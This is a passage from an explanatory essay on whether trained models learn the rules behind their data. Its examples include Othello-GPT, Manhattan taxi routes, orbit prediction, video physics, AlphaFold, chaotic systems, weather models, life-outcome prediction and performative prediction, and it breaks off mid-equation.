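Nobody knows all the rules that govern a harbour, a cell or an economy, so when a model predicts one of them well, it is hard to tell whether it has learned the rules or something else that gives similar predictions. Researchers therefore train models on simpler systems whose rules they already know, such as a board game, a street map or a simulated solar system, and compare what the model learned with the rules that produced the data.

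### Othello

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8-by-8 board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, only on lists of moves, without giving it the board, the disc colours or the rules. Its vocabulary had 60 "words", one for each square that a player can fill (the four in the middle start out full). It had to predict legal moves, whether good or bad.

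After the model was trained on 20 million randomly generated games, its first choice of move was illegal only 0.01 percent of the time, compared with 93 percent for an untrained copy. Memorising games can't explain this. Li and colleagues trained another copy without any games that begin with one particular opening move (a quarter of all possible games), and its error rate on sequences it had never seen was still only 0.02 percent.

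To find out whether the model keeps track of the board, the researchers used a probe, a separate and much smaller program that learns to predict whether a given square is empty, black or white. As the model processes a game, each of its layers produces a list of 512 numbers, and the probe receives only those numbers. The researchers know the real board, so they can train the probe on some games and test it on others. The best probe got 1.7 percent of squares wrong, while a probe of the same kind got about 26 percent wrong on an untrained model.

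The model might contain this information without using it. Li and colleagues therefore adjusted the model's internal numbers in the middle of a game until the probe's output showed a different colour for one disc. Measured against the legal moves on the altered board, the model's new predictions averaged 0.12 errors per position, while its predictions from before the change averaged 2.68. The method worked just as well for positions that no legal game can reach, so the predictions can't have come from memory of similar games.

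That probe was fairly complicated. A linear probe, which only multiplies the 512 numbers by fixed weights and adds them up, had done badly at telling black from white. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, instead used a linear probe to identify whether each disc belonged to the player whose turn it was or to the opponent, and accuracy rose from 75 percent to 99.6 percent. The model had represented the board in a simple form, but in categories that the first researchers had not looked for. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, later trained seven language models of various designs on Othello and recovered the board layout from each with up to 99 percent accuracy.

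A model can represent the board without representing the rules in general form. Nanda and colleagues found that from about the middle of a game onwards, Othello-GPT often computed the legal moves in an earlier layer than the complete board. Late in the game most empty squares are legal moves, so a shortcut may be enough. In *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, a 2024 post on the forum LessWrong, the pseudonymous jylin04 and three colleagues argued that the model relies on many local rules instead of a single general one.

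A local rule might be that a certain square is a legal move if the square to its right holds an opponent's disc and the one after that holds the player's own. There are 960 such rules, one for each possible combination of playable square, direction and number of trapped discs. Together they give the same answers as the general rule, so no test of legal moves on this board could distinguish a model that has the general rule from one that has the full list. The difference would show on a 10-by-10 board, where the general rule still works but the list covers none of the new squares. The list is enough for the weak version of the thesis, but the strong version requires the general rule.

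### Taxi routes in Manhattan

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, trained three models on routes through a map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each training example gave a start, a destination and a list of compass directions for the turns in between. One model learned from shortest routes, another from routes that would be shortest if the distances were slightly different, and the third from random walks.

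All three chose a legal turn almost every time, and the first found the true shortest route for 97 percent of new pairs of places. But legal moves are weak evidence. In a game where players drop discs into seven columns that hold 1,000 each, a program that picks columns at random would move legally in more than 99 percent of positions, even though it contains no information about the board.

Vafa and colleagues therefore designed a stricter test, which they call compression. If two routes have reached the same corner and have the same destination, the same continuations are possible. A model fails if it accepts a continuation after one route and rejects it after the other. The random-walk model scored 0.50 out of 1 on this test, and the other two scored 0.10 or less. When the researchers drew the map implied by the random-walk model's routes, it had streets that pointed in impossible directions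 and passed over other streets. They also drew a map from correct routes with random errors added at the same rate, and it was much closer to the real one.

Detours also caused errors. When the researchers replaced one turn in ten with a random legal turn, the shortest-route model completed 8 percent of its routes correctly, down from 99 percent. The random-walk model still completed all of its routes, but its success rate fell to 51 percent when the researchers replaced three turns in four with the legal turn it had ranked lowest.

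In *World Modeling in Transformers* (September 2026), Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas re-examined the random-walk model and concluded that it did contain a good map after all. They found that it accurately represented 99.6 percent of the intersections. Given the model's internal state and a turn, a probe could identify the next intersection for 89 percent of the moves tested. When they changed the model's internal representation of its position to a different intersection, it usually chose the turn that was right for that intersection.

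The model's mistakes came from losing track of its position. It represents more than 4,500 intersections in a space with only about 244 useful dimensions, so their representations overlap. When the signal for the true position is weak, the signal for another intersection can become stronger, and the model then outputs a turn that is legal at that other intersection. The turn is often legal at the true position too, because intersections with the same possible turns have similar representations. The signal is weakest on long rides that are still far from their destination. These cases made up 0.1 percent of the training data but 5.4 percent of the test.

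Beckmann and colleagues also examined 146 pairs of routes from the compression test. In every pair, including the 94 that failed, the model's internal state after both routes indicated the correct shared corner. The failures arose during the continuations. When the researchers strengthened the correct position in the model's internal state throughout a ride, the share of rides without an illegal turn rose from 91.5 to 97.3 percent, and the compression score rose from 0.52 to 0.69.

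This is good evidence that the map drawn from the model's routes was misleading. It also means that a model can learn the structure of a world and still be unreliable in situations that were rare in training, which is a problem for the middle version of the thesis. And the other two models really did lack a good map:

| Training routes | Training tokens | Compression score | Intersections represented accurately |
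|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 120 million | 0.10 | 13% |
| Nearly shortest | 1.7 billion | 0.05 | 17% |
| Random walks | 4.7 billion | 0.50 | 99.6% |

The kind of route seems to matter more than the amount of data. The second model was much larger than the first and was trained on fourteen times as many tokens, yet it was hardly better. A likely reason is that a driver who always takes the best route never shows what lies beyond a wrong turn. A random walk is closer to a randomized experiment, because its turns don't depend on where the driver wants to go. Most records of human behaviour are more like the shortest routes.

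In a similar comparison using Othello, Vafa and colleagues found that a model trained on random games did well on their tests, while one trained on championship games did badly. But the random set had about 180 times as many games, which could explain the difference.

Even the successful taxi model needed a lot of data to learn a small world. Each street appeared in its training set about 450,000 times on average.

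### Planetary orbits

Johannes Kepler worked out in the early 17th century that planets move in ellipses, which was enough to predict where they would be. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by gravity, a force that also acts on falling apples and the tides. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a model trained to predict orbits would also learn the force that explains them.

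They simulated 10 million solar systems, each with one sun and up to ten planets, and recorded the positions at regular intervals, 20 billion tokens in all. They trained a transformer (the type of network behind language models) with 109 million parameters to predict the next position. Its predictions were very accurate, with a squared error about 6,000 times smaller than that of guessing that each planet stays where it was.

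Vafa and colleagues invented a test called an inductive-bias probe to see what the model had learned. The test gives the model a few examples of a new task and records how it fills in the rest. Unlike the probes used on Othello-GPT, it doesn't examine the inside of the model. If the model has learned Newton's mechanics, its answers should depend on the masses, positions and velocities of the planets, because those determine everything else in Newton's mechanics.

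A simpler world shows the steps. A walker moves left or right along a line of five positions, starting at position 1. The moves "right" and "right, right, left" both end at position 2. The researchers train a model on many such sequences and then do the following:

1. They give each of the five positions a label, 0 or 1, by tossing a coin.
2. They show a copy of the model 100 sequences with the labels of their final positions, and train it briefly to predict the label.
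3. They ask this copy to label many new sequences.
4. They repeat all this with 100 sets of coin tosses, using a fresh copy of the model each time.
5. They check whether sequences that end at the same position get the same label, and whether sequences that end at different positions get labels that vary independently.

The labels are random, so there is no single correct way to extend them, but a model that represents positions will always treat "right" and "right, right, left" alike because they end at the same position. Although the transformer had predicted legal moves perfectly, it scored 0.48 for treating the same position alike and 0.68 for telling different positions apart, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative.

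For orbits, the labels are numbers calculated from the masses, positions and velocities. The researchers compare the model with an "oracle", a simple learner that receives those quantities directly. If the model uses the same quantities, it should make similar predictions for any two situations that the oracle treats alike. Instead, the model often made similar predictions for very different situations and different predictions for similar ones.

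The Othello results suggest caution about this test. Pretraining on games did not improve the transformer's two scores. One stayed at about 0.70, and the other fell from 0.84 to 0.62. Yet when the new task was to say which colour had more discs on the board, the pretrained transformer was right 96 percent of the time, compared with 75 percent for one without pretraining. The pretrained model evidently had useful information about the board that the scores did not measure. Vafa and colleagues found part of the explanation when they trained a model to draw the board. Many of its boards were wrong but allowed exactly the same next moves as the real one. Training had rewarded it for predicting moves, and telling apart positions that allow the same moves does little to improve those predictions.

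They also tested the orbit model on forces directly. First they gave it the true force on the planets of our solar system at 1 percent of the recorded times, and it predicted the rest poorly. Then they trained it on the strength of the force in thousands of simulated systems with one planet each. Light and heavy planets follow the same path, so it is almost impossible to infer a planet's mass from its orbit. The researchers therefore also supplied two known forces from each test system, so the model mainly had to work out how the force changes with distance.

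A program searched for a formula that matched the model's predictions. Newton's law would be $F \propto m_1 m_2 / r^2$. The program found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and none was Newton's. One was

$$F \propto \cos(\cos(2.19\, m_1))$$

which does not depend on distance at all. From the oracle's predictions, the same program recovered the correct law all five times.

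The odd formulas show that the predictions were inaccurate, but they don't show that the model contained five strange laws of gravity, because this kind of search returns a formula for any set of numbers. The oracle's task was also easier, because its inputs included the masses and positions in a convenient form. But Newton also had to work from observed positions, and he had far fewer of them than the orbit model.

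Vafa and colleagues gave a similar task to three language models from 2025, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, without telling them that the numbers were forces. Most of the models' answers were poor, although their training data described Newton's law many times. The test raises the question of whether a model will use a law from its training data when the prompt doesn't mention it. These models are now outdated, but the question applies to newer ones too.

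### What it took to get Newton's forces

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of the failure to how the orbit model received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and treated every interval as a separate word. At the start of training, the model represented neighbouring intervals as no more alike than distant ones, so it had to learn the layout of space from scratch. It learned this layout only imperfectly, and so couldn't compute a force that depends on distance.

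Liu and colleagues therefore gave their own transformer the coordinates as ordinary numbers. But small errors then grew until planets fell into the sun or flew away, because the model uses each predicted position as input for the next. Adding a little random noise to the positions during training solved this by teaching the model to correct for errors.

With these two changes the model predicted orbits well, but it apparently did so in Kepler's way, by fitting an ellipse to the past positions and continuing along it. When the model was given the previous 100 positions, linear probes could recover the size and shape of the ellipse from its internal state almost perfectly, with an $R^2$ of 0.998 (1 is a perfect match, and 0 is no better than always guessing the average). They recovered the force less accurately, with an $R^2$ of about 0.9.

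The third change was to let the model see only the last two positions. The match for the force then rose to 0.999, and the match for the ellipse fell to about 0.9. The reason lies in Newton's equations. If $\vec{r}_t$ is the planet's position relative to the sun at step $t$ and $\Delta t$ is a short time between steps, then

$$\vec{r}_{t+1} \approx 2\vec{r}_t - \vec{r}_{t-1} - \frac{GM}{|\vec{r}_t|^3}\,\vec{r}_t\,(\Delta t)^2$$

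The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line at constant speed. The last term is the effect of the sun's pull. In the simulation $GM$ was 1 and $\Delta t$ was 0.2, so the pull moves the planet by 0.04 at a distance of 1, and by 0.01 at a distance of 2. A model that has only two positions can't fit an ellipse through many points, so it has to compute the pull to predict accurately.

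Liu and colleagues got something like Newton's force out of a general-purpose network, with much less physics built in than earlier attempts had needed. In 2023, for example, Pablo Lemos and colleagues recovered the law of gravity from orbits with a network that contained Newton's laws of motion. But the limit of two positions that Liu and colleagues set also builds in substantial physics, because it assumes that a planet's present position and velocity alone determine what happens next. They chose the limit because they knew that Newton's equations have this form.

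The task was also simpler, because every sun had the same mass. From two positions, a model can work out where a planet is and how fast it is going, but not how strongly its sun pulls. In the earlier study the suns ranged from half to five times the mass of ours, and a model limited to two positions could not have told them apart. Also, the probes can find a force only if somebody already knows to look for it. Liu and colleagues think that a model with Newton's forces would cope better with situations unlike its training data, but they call this speculation.

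The most awkward result for the thesis is that the ellipse model made better predictions. Small errors in the positions affect it less, because it averages over many positions. Training that rewards accurate prediction therefore favoured Kepler's description over Newton's. But the compression argument relies on varied records, and all the data here described single planets orbiting identical suns, so the result does not refute it. A model might have had more to gain from learning the force if the data had included tides, or three stars of similar mass orbiting each other, which do not follow simple ellipses.

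### Generated video

In *How Far Is Video Generation from World Model?* (2024), Bingyi Kang and colleagues tested video models on some of the simplest laws of mechanics. They simulated videos of plain shapes moving at constant speed, colliding or flying along a curve. Given the first few frames, the models had to generate the rest. For speeds and sizes within the range of the training data, the predictions became almost perfect as the researchers added data and enlarged the models. Outside that range the models failed, and more data and larger models did not help.

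A gliding shape follows the rule $x(t) = x_0 + vt$, which works for any speed $v$. A model that had learned this rule could predict the motion of a shape faster than any it had seen before. Kang and colleagues concluded that the models were instead imitating the most similar training example. Colour mattered most in judging similarity, followed by size, speed and shape. A ball could therefore turn into a square if the squares in the training videos had its colour.

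The results were better when the test combined familiar objects in new ways. As the number of scene types in the training data grew from 6 to 60, the share of videos with obvious physical errors fell from 67 to 10 percent. More variety did not help with speeds outside the training range.

Physics-IQ, a test that Saman Motamed and colleagues published in 2025, uses videos of real events. The researchers filmed 66 scenes, such as objects falling or liquids mixing, twice each because real events never repeat exactly. A model gets the beginning of a video and generates the next five seconds. A score of 100 means the generated video matches the real one as well as the two recordings match each other. The best model scored about 30. Models that produced more realistic-looking videos did not reliably score higher.

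Those models are now old, and newer ones produce much more convincing motion. *Can World Simulators Reason?* (2025) mentions that Google's Veo 3 can show a basketball bouncing believably down a staircase. But this is an example, not a measurement, and the model could have learned the motion from the many existing videos of bouncing balls.

Text prompts make such examples harder to interpret. *A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models* (2026) points out that if somebody asks for a video of a falling apple, the apple may fall because the model has learned how objects move or because the prompt mentioned falling. A better test would show an apple whose stem has just snapped, without saying what happens next.

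Scoring is difficult too. *WorldModelBench* (2025) gives a video one point for each of five physical requirements it meets, such as that solid objects do not pass through each other and that nothing floats in defiance of gravity. Checks of this kind catch gross errors, but a video could pass them all and still have the wrong law of gravity. For example, a stone that fell only half the correct 4.9 metres in its first second would not be floating, so it could pass the gravity check.

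*World Models*, a survey from June 2026, concludes that current video models have picked up regularities that go along with physical behaviour, such as that things fall and liquids flow, but do not enforce the laws as strict constraints. That alone doesn't show that they failed to learn the laws, since a network that had learned a law would still make small errors. Kang's test is more informative, because a model with the right rule should keep its errors small at new speeds. The survey leaves open whether passive video could be enough or whether a model must also act on the world.

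### Protein structures

Proteins are chains of amino acids that fold into complicated shapes. AlphaFold's success at predicting those shapes is the strongest case for learning physical relationships from records. AlphaFold learned from known structures and from the sequences of related proteins in many species. If two amino acids touch in the folded protein and one changes during evolution, the other often has to change too. Positions that change together in many species are therefore probably close together in the folded protein.

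A program can use this clue without calculating forces between atoms. The clue works well for natural proteins, which have an evolutionary history. To find out whether a model has also learned the underlying chemistry, researchers change a protein in a way that evolution did not and check whether the prediction changes as it should. This tests the middle version of the thesis, because replacing an amino acid is an intervention.

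In 2025, Matthew Masters and colleagues tested whether programs such as AlphaFold 3, which predict where a small molecule will attach to a protein, had learned the physics of binding. They used a protein that binds ATP, the molecule that supplies cells with energy. In one test they replaced the amino acids around the binding site with glycine, the smallest amino acid, which removed most of the contacts that hold ATP in place. In another they replaced them with phenylalanine, which is bulky and should fill the site. The programs still tended to put ATP in its original position. They seemed to have learned where ATP binds in this family of proteins more than the physical reasons it binds there.

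*Towards Accurate Prediction of Mutation-Induced Changes in Protein Structure* (2026) found something similar for protein shapes. It compared AlphaFold 3's predictions with measured structures of proteins that differed from the normal version by a single amino acid. It used the slight differences between repeated measurements of the same protein as a baseline. AlphaFold 3 missed the changes caused by the mutations that deform a protein most, and it did worse than the baseline on those mutations. In one example, it predicted a shape much like the normal protein's.

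AlphaFold's predictions can also change too much when a protein is altered slightly. *On the Robustness of AlphaFold* (2023) searched for small alterations that greatly change the predictions, and found proteins for which replacing five amino acids out of hundreds or more produced a very different predicted shape. This is weaker evidence of an error, because a small alteration can also change a protein's real shape. Researchers have designed two proteins that differ in a single amino acid and fold differently. Only measuring the altered protein's shape can show whether the prediction was wrong.

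The failures on mutants make sense given the data. Most single changes hardly affect a protein's shape, so a model that predicts the usual shape will nearly always be close. Evolution also removes many proteins that fail to fold, so natural sequences contain few examples of what goes wrong. Laboratories can create such examples. In 2023 Kotaro Tsuboyama and colleagues reported about 776,000 measurements of the stability of small proteins, most of them altered versions of known ones. The measurements show which changes make a protein unfold, but not what shape it takes afterwards.

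## Chaotic systems and human societies

A model that learned Newton's law of gravity would predict orbits well. In a chaotic system, a model could learn every rule exactly and still predict badly. In human societies, the relationships a model has learned can change, sometimes because someone has published a prediction.

### Chaos

A one-line rule is enough to produce the first problem:

$$x_{n+1} = 4x_n(1 - x_n)$$

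If $x_0 = 0.3$, the next values are 0.84, 0.5376 and 0.9943. A learner could find this rule with very little data, because plotting each value against the one before gives points on a parabola, and three points determine a parabola. But if the first value was really 0.300001, the true sequence stays close to this one for a while, and after about twenty steps one is useless for predicting the other.

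Mathematicians call such systems chaotic. A small error $e_0$ in the starting values grows on average as

$$e(t) = e_0\, e^{\lambda t}$$

until it is as large as the system's normal variation. The number $\lambda$ sets the speed, and the error doubles every $\ln 2/\lambda$. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz came across this in 1961, when he restarted a simple computer model of the weather with a number rounded from 0.506127 to 0.506 and got completely different weather.

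Suppose that errors in a weather forecast double every two days. Measuring today's weather a thousand times more accurately would then extend useful forecasts by about 20 days, because an error takes about ten doublings to grow a thousandfold ($2^{10} = 1{,}024$). A millionfold improvement would add about 40 days. These figures are probably too optimistic, because errors in small features such as single clouds double much faster than errors in large ones. In 2019 Fuqing Zhang and colleagues estimated that daily weather outside the tropics can be forecast only about two weeks ahead, however good the measurements.

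Hakim and Agrawal (2026), in *Gray Swan Factory*, show how much a weather forecast can depend on its starting conditions. Hurricane Fiona moved north over the Atlantic in 2022. They made small changes to the starting conditions in a learned weather model, which turned the simulated Fiona into a storm like Hurricane Sandy, which had turned west into the American coast in 2012. They searched for changes that would do this, so random errors of the same size would usually matter less.

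How much chaos matters depends on the timescale. The orbits of the inner planets are chaotic too, but errors in predicting them take about ten million years to grow tenfold, so the harbour's tide table remains reliable. Chaos also leaves many averages predictable. Almost any starting value in the one-line rule leads to the same long-run frequencies, with about a fifth of the values below 0.1. Similarly, nobody can forecast the weather on a particular day next July, but it will probably be warmer than in January.

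Chaos therefore limits forecasting much more than it limits learning the relationships, and the weak version of the thesis is about forecasting. A defender can fairly say that a model which captured the laws of the atmosphere but couldn't forecast the weather three months ahead would have learned what there was to learn.

### The argument that complex systems cannot be modelled

In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, first published in 2022, Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith draw the much stronger conclusion that neither machines with general human-level intelligence nor a singularity will ever exist. Landgrebe founded an AI company, and Smith is a philosopher who works on how to organise scientific data. They argue that a machine with general intelligence would have to emulate the human brain and nervous system, that this requires a mathematical model good enough to predict the system's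 behaviour, and that no such model is possible for a complex system. They compare such a machine to a perpetual motion machine because, in their view, mathematics rules it out, whatever the hardware or the amount of data.

The claim about complex systems bears on the thesis because cells, economies and the weather are all complex. Simon (2023), a philosopher who reviewed the book for the journal *Dialectica*, lists the seven features the book uses to define complex systems. A complex system gains and loses parts over time. Its parts are of different kinds and interact in ways that depend on their kind. Several physical forces act in it at once, a supply of energy keeps it away from equilibrium, and its boundary with its surroundings keeps shifting. It is also chaotic and non-ergodic.

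The last feature carries most of the formal argument. A process $X$ is ergodic if its average over a long time equals its average over all possible cases:

$$\lim_{T\to\infty}\frac{1}{T}\int_0^T X(t)\,dt = E[X]$$

*Why machines will still not rule the world* (Landgrebe and Smith, 2026) uses a gamble from the physicist Ole Peters to show that an average over many people can differ greatly from what happens to a typical person over time. In each round, a coin toss multiplies a player's money by 1.5 or by 0.6. The average over all players grows by 5 percent a round, since $(1.5 + 0.6)/2 = 1.05$. But a player who wins half her rounds loses 10 percent of her money every two rounds, since $1.5 \times 0.6 = 0.9$. If everybody starts with 100 dollars, then after 100 rounds the average is about 13,000 dollars, while the typical player has about 50 cents.

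Landgrebe and Smith then argue that a non-ergodic process will produce cases after training that come from a different distribution than the training data, so a low training error doesn't guarantee a low error on those cases. If the distribution does change, they are right about training error, as the theory of PAC learning also implies. But a process can be non-ergodic without its distribution changing. In the gamble, each round has the same two outcomes with the same probabilities, so a learner that watched a few hundred rounds could work out both the growing average and the ruin of the typical player. Landgrebe and Smith reply that this simple example does not generalise to real complex systems. That may be so, but then somebody has to check for each system whether the relationships stay the same for long enough to learn them.

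Two standard arguments for the power of computers don't settle the matter either. A theorem from around 1990 shows that a large enough neural network can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region to any desired accuracy. Landgrebe and Smith point out that the theorem assumes a fixed function and doesn't establish whether training will find the right network. The physicist David Deutsch has proposed that a universal computer could simulate any finite physical system. Landgrebe and Smith answer that nobody could measure the starting state of the roughly $10^{26}$ particles in a brain, or write down the equation for all of them. Both replies are fair, although people seldom need to track every particle to make a prediction. Engineers, for example, can calculate the pressure in a boiler without tracking its molecules.

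Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, objects that the book shows only a practical impossibility with current mathematics, not a logical one. One of the book's examples of mathematical impossibility is a general formula for the motion of several bodies that attract each other. Simon cites two NASA asteroid missions, DART and OSIRIS-REx, as evidence that good enough approximations can often be found. DART hit its target in 2022 without a general formula, because computers can calculate the motion step by step.

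Simon also doubts that intelligence requires the kind of model that the book rules out. People don't have complete models of hurricanes or stock market crashes. If they cope with such events anyway, a machine could cope with incomplete models too. If they don't, human-level intelligence doesn't require coping with them. Landgrebe and Smith hold that the brain responds adequately to new situations "without any preparation". This means they accept that some physical system can do it, but it doesn't explain why a computer couldn't.

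Landgrebe and Smith accept partial models. In *Why machines do not understand* (2023), an earlier reply to a critic, they called a weather forecast a "partial emulation" of the weather. This is compatible with the thesis, which concerns the important relationships in a system and not everything the system does. Their more specific prediction, that models will fail on sequences absent from their training data, is already false for simple worlds. Othello-GPT almost always chose legal moves in games whose opening was absent from its training data.

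### Weather models that learned from records

The atmosphere has nearly all the features on the list, and its records are the best of any complex system. The traditional way to forecast it is to solve the equations of moving air and heat on a grid that covers the planet. A learned model takes the temperature, wind and pressure at the grid points and, without being given the equations, predicts their values six or twelve hours later. It then uses that prediction as the next input. Because the atmosphere is chaotic, forecasters run either kind of model about 50 times from slightly different starting points or with some randomness added, and treat the spread of the results as a measure of uncertainty.

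In *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) compared learned models' tropical cyclone forecasts with those of the physics-based model at the European weather centre, ECMWF. They turned each set of forecast runs into a map of the storm's probable location and checked how much probability the map gave to its actual location. On this measure, Google DeepMind's FGN beat the physics model on about 90 percent of 41 storms in 2025, and its GenCast did so on 78 percent. But both underestimated the strongest winds, which the physics model forecast more accurately.

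FGN's training scored each quantity at each place separately. Yet in the storms it produced, stronger winds accompanied lower central pressure almost as consistently as in the reference data (rank correlations of $-0.83$ and $-0.88$, respectively). This shows that a model can pick up a physical relationship that its training did not score directly, though Chalumeau and colleagues caution that it doesn't show that FGN has learned the mechanism.

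These models are good evidence against the view that complex systems never stay the same long enough to learn from. They are weaker evidence that records alone are enough, because physics helped to make the records. The main training set, ERA5, is a reanalysis, which ECMWF produced by running a physics-based weather model over past decades and repeatedly correcting it with measurements from stations, balloons and satellites. The model filled in the weather where and when nobody had measured it. Most learned models also start each forecast from an estimate of the current weather that a physics model helped to produce, although *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) mentions the first ones that start from raw observations.

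The learned models may also have inherited some mistakes this way. ERA5 underestimates the strongest cyclone winds, and the winds in FGN and GenCast remained close to those in ERA5 even after further training on better data.

### Weather outside the records

In 2026 Zhongwei Zhang and colleagues reported that physics models beat learned ones at forecasting record-breaking heat, cold and wind, which suggested that the learned models had trouble going beyond their data. Zhang then co-wrote *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (Biegert, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which found that the ranking in such comparisons depends heavily on the scoring. If researchers check only the days when a record was broken, a forecaster who predicts a record every day gets an excellent score, because false alarms aren't counted. The physics model predicted extremes more often than the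 learned models did, so this scoring favoured it. Under scores that also count false alarms, the learned models generally did better.

Another difficulty is that many learned models give a single best guess, trained to have a small average squared error. If there is a 20 percent chance of 40 degrees and an 80 percent chance of 30, the best such guess is 32, so the model won't predict 40 even if it has the probabilities exactly right. Wessel and colleagues therefore compared full sets of forecasts for 2022. They counted a temperature as a record if it was higher than any in the same place, month and hour between 1979 and 2017. Their main measure was the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and what happened (1 for a record, 0 for none). Three days ahead, FGN's score for records was 24 percent better than the physics model's.

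Between 39 and 45 percent of the records were hotter than all of the physics model's runs, compared with 9 to 17 percent for FGN. A standard statistical correction lowered the physics model's figure to between 9 and 16 percent, so much of its error was easy to fix. But the correction improved its Brier score for records by only 14 percent, which still left it behind FGN.

But a local record is an easy test of whether a model can go beyond its data. London had never recorded 40 degrees before July 2022, but ERA5 contains many days that hot in Spain and Iraq. In 2025, Y. Qiang Sun and colleagues set up a harder test using several versions of the learned model FourCastNet. They trained one version on all the data and another without any cyclones of categories 3 to 5, then tested them on category 5 storms. The version trained without strong cyclones was just as good at forecasting ordinary weather,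 but it could not forecast the strongest storms accurately. Versions trained without the strong cyclones of only one ocean region had some success with category 5 storms in that region.

So the model could apply what it had learned about violent storms in one ocean to another, but it could not infer violent storms from weak ones, even though the same equations of moving air apply to both. FourCastNet is an early model, and newer ones may not fail in the same way. But its failure resembles that of the video models at speeds outside their training range. It suggests that FourCastNet had learned how storms of various strengths behave, but not the laws it would have needed to predict a stronger one.

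### Predicting individual lives

Nobody has equations for a human life, so social scientists have no physics model to compare predictions with, but they can measure how accurate the predictions are. In the Fragile Families Challenge, whose results Matthew Salganik and colleagues published in 2020, 160 teams used data on about 4,200 American families to predict six outcomes at age 15, including the child's school grades and whether the family had been evicted. Researchers had followed the children from birth and collected nearly 13,000 variables about each family by the time the child was nine.

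The organisers scored predictions on families whose outcomes the teams had not seen:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (y_i - \hat{y}_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i - \bar{y})^2}$$

Here $y_i$ is the true outcome, $\hat{y}_i$ is the prediction and $\bar{y}$ is the average in the training data. The best entries scored about 0.2 for grades and material hardship and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. A score of 0.2 means the typical error is only 11 percent smaller than from always guessing the average. A simple formula with four variables, three of them about the mother, did almost as well as the best machine learning models. The teams also tended to make large errors on the same families, whatever method they used.

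In 2024 Ian Lundberg and colleagues, some of whom had run the challenge, tried to find out why. They interviewed 40 of the families at length and separated the expected error into two parts:

$$\underbrace{E\left[\mathrm{Var}(Y \mid X)\right]}_{\text{irreducible}} + \underbrace{E\left[\left(E[Y \mid X] - \hat{f}(X)\right)^2\right]}_{\text{learning error}}$$

The first part is how much the outcome $Y$ varies among families with identical data $X$. Even the best possible model has this error. Some of it comes from things that happened after the last survey, such as a death in the family when the child was twelve. The rest comes from things that nobody asked about or that were measured only crudely. The second part is the gap between the model $\hat{f}$ and the best possible one. It shrinks with more families or better methods.

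A defender of the thesis can point out that 4,200 families is a tiny dataset by current standards. Forty interviews also can't show how large each part of the error is. But adding more families would reduce only the part that comes from having too few of them. To reduce the other part, researchers would need different data about each family, and some of it doesn't exist when they make the prediction.

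Germans Sávcisens, Sune Lehmann and colleagues had data on far more people for their life2vec project, which used Danish government registers covering about six million. They wrote each life as a sequence of events, such as a diagnosis, a new job or a move, and used the sequences to train a network like those behind language models. One task was to predict which people between 35 and 65 would die within four years. On a test group split evenly between people who died and people who survived, the model was right about 78 percent of the time, better than life tables and several other methods.

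That is a real improvement, but the figure is easy to misread because far fewer than half of the population die. Suppose that 2 in 100 do, and that the model correctly classifies 78 percent of both those who die and those who survive. Among 10,000 people, 200 will die, and the model flags 156 of them. It also flags 22 percent of the 9,800 survivors, which is 2,156 people. Only about 7 percent of those flagged will die. That is more than three times the average rate, which a pension fund would find useful, but each person flagged is still very likely to survive.

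### When people respond to a policy or a forecast

Social relationships can also change because people adjust to them. The economist Robert Lucas made this argument in 1976 about models that governments used to plan economic policy, and economists call it the Lucas critique. His best-known target was the observation that unemployment tends to be low when inflation is high. Suppose the true relationship is

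$$u = 5 - 0.5\,(\pi - \pi^e)$$

where $u$ is unemployment in percent, $\pi$ is inflation and $\pi^e$ is the inflation that people expect. Only surprises matter, for example because employers hire more workers when prices rise faster than the wages they have agreed to pay. For decades inflation moves between 1 and 3 percent and everybody expects 2. The records then fit the formula $u = 6 - 0.5\pi$ perfectly.

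A government sees this and raises inflation to 6 percent permanently. The formula predicts that unemployment will fall to 3 percent. It does at first, but then people come to expect 6 percent inflation and negotiate their wages accordingly, so unemployment returns to 5 percent. The formula fails because its constant depended on the inflation people expected. Even an experiment could mislead the government. If it tried 6 percent inflation for a month, unemployment would fall, because people wouldn't have time to adjust their expectations.

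Lucas wanted economists to model what people want and what they can do, because a new policy changes these less than it changes people's habits. The critique doesn't show that such relationships are unlearnable. In the example, the formula with $\pi^e$ never changes, and a learner with records from many countries under different policies might find it. But somebody has to measure or infer expectations, and a policy that no country has tried may change something that was constant in all the records.

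Forecasts can have the same effect as policies. Juan Perdomo and colleagues worked out the mathematics in 2020 under the name performative prediction. In ordinary learning, the data come from a fixed distribution. In their version the distribution $D(\theta)$ depends on the model $\theta$ that somebody has put into use, so the expected error is

$$\mathrm{PR}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{Z \sim D(\theta)}\left[\ell(Z; \theta)\right]$$

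where $\ell(Z;\theta)$ is the model's error on case $Z$. The model appears twice, once because it makes the prediction and once because it influences what happens.

Suppose a harbour master publishes a forecast of how many ships will arrive on Saturday. Skippers hate queues, so if she forecasts $\theta$ ships, $60 - 0.5\theta$ come on average. Each week she forecasts the number that came the week before. If she starts with 60, then 30 ships come. She forecasts 30, and 45 come, then 37.5 on average, then about 41, and the forecasts settle at 40. A forecast of 40 is correct because, when skippers respond to it, 40 ships come on average. Perdomo and colleagues call such a model stable.

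If the skippers react more strongly, so that $60 - 1.2\theta$ come, retraining doesn't settle. A forecast of 30 brings 24 ships, a forecast of 24 brings about 31, and the swings keep getting larger. Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining settles on a stable model if

$$\varepsilon < \frac{\gamma}{\beta}$$

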